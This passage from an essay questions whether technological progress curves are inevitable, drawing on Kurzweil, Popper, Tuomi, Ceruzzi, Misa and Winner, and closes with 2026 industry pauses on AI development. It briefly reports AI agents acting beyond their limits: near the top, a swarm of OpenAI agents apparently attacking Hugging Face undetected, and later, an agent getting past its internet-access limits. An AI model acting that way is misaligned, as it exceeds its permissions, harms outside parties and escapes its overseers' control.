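This remark combines two inconsistent ideas. If control is an illusion, people do not have it now. But Kurzweil's reason is the speed of future progress, which implies that they do have it until that progress happens. Speed alone would not take it away. An ordinary computer carries out billions of operations a second, too many for anyone to follow, and its owner can still switch it off. To get from speed to loss of control, he needs another premise, such as that the machines might resist, belong to too many people to switch off at once, or do their damage before anyone notices.

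An incident in July 2026 is an example of the last possibility. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried it out, and only then moved to contain them. OpenAI had the means to shut the agents down sooner but didn't know it needed to.

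Kurzweil has also argued that stopping technological progress would mean giving up capitalism and economic competition. This is a better argument, but it concerns what we would lose by stopping. Stopping could still be possible even if the loss were far too great to justify it.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic objection to predicting the future from past trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the idea that history follows laws of development. A law, in his sense, holds wherever its conditions are met. For example, the pressure of a gas rises when it is heated in a closed container. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, such as the growth of Europe's population between 1500 and 1900. Laws can explain a trend only together with the conditions of the time, and the trend lasts only as long as those conditions do.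 Popper thought the typical mistake of historical prophets was to forget the conditions and treat the trend as absolute.

He remarked that even a trend that had lasted hundreds of years, such as population growth, might change within a decade. The growth rate of world population did peak about ten years after the book came out.

Kurzweil has an answer to the simplest form of this objection, since he offers a mechanism as well as a trend. But the mechanism also depends on engineers using each generation of tools to build the next, and on somebody continuing to pay them. The law of accelerating returns is therefore at best conditional, and people can affect whether its conditions are met.

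Popper's other well-known argument is weaker against progress curves. He held that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. Since history depends on what people know, he concluded that nobody can predict its course either. However, chip makers' roadmaps set dates for performance that no engineer yet knew how to reach, and the industry often met those dates. People can therefore forecast roughly how good a technology will be without knowing how it will work. Popper accepted that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction.

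### Tuomi's attack on the first claim

The researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the trend had not even held. Much as Mollick did later, he said Moore's law seemed accurate because people kept changing what it measured, from the chip with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chip available, and then to processor power or computing per dollar.

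Moore's 1975 review of his own forecast is Tuomi's best example. Moore calculated that chips had become 20 times larger since 1959 and their components 32 times denser, which multiplies to 640 components on a chip. He had predicted 65,000, and he attributed the missing factor of a hundred to "circuit and device cleverness". His example of a current chip was a 16,384-bit memory device, which Intel stopped making soon afterward. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000.

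Tuomi also tested the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. He concluded that it never had, but his arithmetic is wrong. The table uses estimates he cites, by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, of how fast quality-adjusted desktop computer prices fell.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time given by Tuomi | Actual halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
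| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

Tuomi seems to have calculated how long a quantity growing by 18, 34 or 41 percent a year takes to double. That is longer than a price falling by the same percentage takes to halve. On the corrected figures, prices in the late 1990s fell slightly faster than the 18-month rule implies. But he cites another study that found a fall of only 17 percent a year for 1995–2000, so the matter was not settled. He is still right that there was no single steady rate.

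He then argues that so many people believed in the law because it offered a compact and "deceptively exact" way to express a belief in technological determinism. In a later, economic version, people would buy computers because they would be ridiculously cheap. Both versions put the future of society in the hands of technical experts. This may well explain the law's popularity, but it doesn't show whether the trend was real, because people can hold determinist beliefs about real trends too.

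Tuomi's history of demand is stronger evidence against inevitability. By his account, the chip industry ran into trouble several times, and each time a new market rescued it: first digital watches and calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the personal computer in the mid-1980s, and then the Web. Most of these were invented outside the chip industry. Tuomi expected this luck to run out once computing grew so large that ordinary demand held it back. He was much too early, since computing per dollar kept rising fast for two more decades. AI has since become another such market. Each of the five rescues depended on someone inventing something people wanted, even though together they look like a pattern.

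### Ceruzzi's challenge to his colleagues

One of the best arguments for the determinist side comes from a historian of computing. Paul Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, put it to his own profession in the journal *Technology and Culture*. He set it out again in a post from 2008, IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*. The argument has five steps:

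1. Historians of technology hold that social and political forces shape technical change.
2. If they are right, great social and political changes should leave a mark on the record of a technology.
3. There have been many such changes since 1960, including the upheavals in the United States during the 1960s alone.
4. None of them shows in the curve of chip density, which has grown at a nearly constant rate.
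5. Something else must therefore drive chip density, and with it everything that has followed from cheaper memory and faster processors.

Ceruzzi suggested that social construction, the theory that social groups decide what a technology becomes, might be unfounded. In a later post he wrote that he didn't really believe this and had meant to provoke. He still called Moore's law "unnerving" for historians, and he left open what drives it.

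Another of Ceruzzi's posts for the IT History Society, *Moore's Law, Steve Case, and YouTube*, is about the effects of the trend. In 1999 Steve Case, the head of the internet company AOL, wanted to combine an online community with television, and thought he needed a merger with the media giant Time Warner to do it. The merger failed. A few years later YouTube did much the same thing at a small fraction of the cost, because bandwidth and video had become cheap. Ceruzzi concludes that historians of computing "have no choice but to follow the computer".

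The second step in his main argument is the weak one. A steady curve can mean that people kept adjusting what they did to hold it steady. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at about the same temperature whatever the weather. Someone who saw only the temperature record might conclude that neither the weather nor the heating made a difference, although the heating would use much more fuel in January. Similarly, research effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same.

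The fourth step is also doubtful for the decade Ceruzzi chose, because the chips of 1965 to 1968 fell short of Moore's curve. Tuomi explains that more complex circuits were also more specialised, and Moore remembered discussing how to produce several hundred new types of part every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. Memory chips and microprocessors solved the problem because one design could serve many customers. The shortfall came from a lack of demand rather than from student protest, but that was still a social cause, and it left a gap in the record.

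Cheap computing made it possible for a small company to run YouTube, but that doesn't mean the service had to take the form it did. American copyright law protected websites from damages for what their users uploaded, provided they removed it on request. Under a stricter law, the same bandwidth might have served a few licensed broadcasters.

### Misa, Winner and the alternatives

Thomas Misa, a historian who directed the Charles Babbage Institute, replied to Ceruzzi that technical change is "a contingent construction shaped by political forces". Misa (2019), in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, seeks a middle position. He divides history into eras whose economic and political structures encourage certain technologies "and not others". In his account, chips went from about 2,000 transistors to 600 million between 1975 and 2005, which is a doubling every 20 months, though he gives 18.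 Like Mody, he attributes Moore's law to the industry's shared targets, and he calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Tuomi, another of the main critics of determinism, rejects this explanation and says the law never drove the industry. Misa has the better case for the roadmap years, and Tuomi for the years before them.

Misa's approach raises the question of which technologies lacked support during the era, which a progress curve can't answer. IBM worked for many years on computers with superconducting circuits and gave up in 1983, partly because ordinary silicon kept improving. The money and skill that went into silicon helped make every rival look worse. Nobody knows what superconducting computers would be like today if they had received half a century of comparable investment.

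In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), the political theorist Langdon Winner writes that our refrigerators use electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. He was criticizing writers who described technology as a force of nature, such as the economist Lester Thurow, who called it "tectonic". Winner thought these writers got lecture fees and book contracts by claiming special knowledge of the future, while their readers took comfort in believing that the future was already decided. He worried that people who should be deciding how to use technology in schools, clinics and workplaces would see no point in trying, in which case a trend that everyone considered inescapable would probably become so.

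He also criticised a *Forbes* article that described electronic tracking as a threat to freedom but concluded that it was practically here and people should "let the chips fall". Twenty years later, California passed a general consumer privacy law, which showed that legislation was an option, although it didn't end tracking.

Winner goes too far when he claims that nothing in technological change is historically necessary. In the refrigerator case, the choice of motor was open, but gas and electric models both replaced the icebox, so the case does not show that households might have gone on buying blocks of ice. Determinism is generally more plausible for broad categories than for particular designs. Kremer's isolated societies, for example, differed in many details, but their general level of technology followed the size of their land. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern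 societies that took surprisingly different technological paths, and suggests that there are more workable paths than people assume. It also considers the objection that such cases may have little bearing on the modern world. Long-run progress curves show only the broadest categories, so they make technology look more determined than a closer view would.

### What the graph leaves out

A progress curve doesn't show the companies, armies or customers involved. It plots each machine as a step toward the next, so progress seems to result from the passage of time alone. It also shows no alternative paths. *Electric Dreams* describes the determinist view of computing history as the belief that what happened had to happen because it did happen. A contributor to Edge's *Moore's Law* similarly complains that a simple curve has led people to see the whole digital era as one linear story.

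ENIAC shows how much a single data point on a progress curve can leave out. Operators had to rewire the machine for each new problem. Ensmenger (2012), in *The Digital Construction of Technology*, describes how the project's leaders considered this work clerical and gave it to women with low status. The leaders expected programming to be almost mechanical, but it turned out to be extraordinarily difficult, and by the end of the 1950s software had replaced hardware as the industry's main obstacle.

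Ensmenger thinks hardware lends itself to triumphant stories of inexorable progress, while the history of software is full of conflict and disappointment. Writing the code takes at most a third of the effort, and up to two-thirds of the cost comes after the system is in use, as rules, offices and other programs change around it. He also writes that more than three-quarters of software projects are never completed. That looks too high, since companies in a 1994 survey cancelled about 31 percent. But a progress curve would look very different if even a third of the projects it included had been cancelled.

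The omissions also affect what people think the trend line means for them. Moore complained that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz computer with Windows 95 than on his old 60-megahertz one with Windows 3.1, even though a performance graph would show a threefold improvement.

Every graph leaves things out, so a progress graph can be accurate without showing the decisions behind the trend. It is a mistake to conclude from the graph that there were no decisions. This mistake can matter because visions of the future help to create it. An article by Ensmenger in Communications of the ACM argues that talk of a "computer revolution" was central to getting people to accept an unfamiliar machine. It adds that organisations often bought computers to gain central control, to advance somebody's career or just to look modern. In these cases managers first decided what they wanted, and the claim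 that society had to adapt gave them a respectable reason. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is wrong.

### Regular totals and free choices

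A defender of progress curves can accept that people make choices. In 1857 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle pointed out that about the same proportion of letter-writers forgot to write the address every year, and took this as evidence that laws govern human action. Yet the regularity didn't force anybody to forget an address. Many small decisions, made for different reasons, can add up to a steady total. Kurzweil similarly says that every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he finds it remarkable that such chaos produces smooth trends.

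This reply answers critics who think that any regularity in history contradicts human freedom. It doesn't support the claim that nobody could stop the trend, because an institution can change a total that no individual controls. The reply also assumes many decision-makers. The decisions of hundreds of chipmakers tend to average out, but when three firms make the most advanced processors and a handful of companies train the leading AI models, one company's decision can affect the whole curve.

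Competition is the more serious obstacle to stopping. In IEEE Spectrum, Mody compares Moore's law to legislation because people made both, though most have only a small and indirect say in either. A single driver can't switch to the right side of the road while everyone else drives on the left, but Sweden decided to switch as a country and did so on one morning in September 1967.

Slowing a technological race is harder than switching the side of the road a country drives on, as Sweden did. No Swedish driver gained anything by staying on the left once everyone else had moved to the right, but a company can gain a great deal by carrying on when all its rivals slow down. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a way to check that everybody is keeping to it and a penalty for those who don't.

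Even intense competition has not always kept a curve going. The first nuclear explosion, in 1945, released energy equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. The largest, a Soviet test in 1961, released about 50 million tons. Over those sixteen years the record doubled roughly every 18 months, the same rate as in the popular version of Moore's law. Nobody has broken it since. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963, in the middle of the Cold War, when both could already tell that more accurate missiles made larger bombs pointless. They gave up little by stopping, and they went on competing over the number and accuracy of their weapons. Stopping a trend that is still profitable is harder, but this case shows that rivals can abandon a trend.

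A forecast can also give people a reason to change course, which is what von Foerster and his coauthors intended with their population curve. The computer scientist Bill Joy accepted Kurzweil's view of what technology would soon be able to do, and concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research. In public debates, Kurzweil usually defended Joy's forecast but rejected his remedy. Since they agreed on the forecast, their disagreement had to come from what they valued and what they thought people could do.

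### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

AI companies faced this question in practice in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve themselves. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

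Amodei's position makes sense only if the second claim is separate from the third. He expects rapid progress to continue if nobody acts, which is why he wants people to act.

Some companies had already stopped parts of their work. In August OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. By 25 September OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got past the limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of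 a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

President Trump made a policy decision not to slow AI. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He gave no sign of thinking that the country was unable to slow AI, and a government can refuse to slow it only if it has the power to do so.

These events refute a strong version of the third claim, that companies can't interrupt their own progress. But each company paused alone, for weeks, and mostly after something had gone wrong, so the events don't show that several rivals could slow down together for a year, which is the more important question. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic, the same company that called for a slower pace, had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so unless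 it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The next few weeks were mixed. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced its next model, with restricted access, on 30 September. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It covers oversight, not the speed of development. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue whose next exchange is due by November. These steps could make a coordinated slowdown easier to check, but nobody had agreed to one by 7 October.

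A progress curve would not show the August pause. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A complete two-week halt would leave the best score about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been. Two editions of Epoch AI's table differ by 0.4 points on the score of a single older model. A historian looking back at the curve in 2060 might well wonder, as Ceruzzi did about the 1960s, why the events of the time had no visible effect on it.
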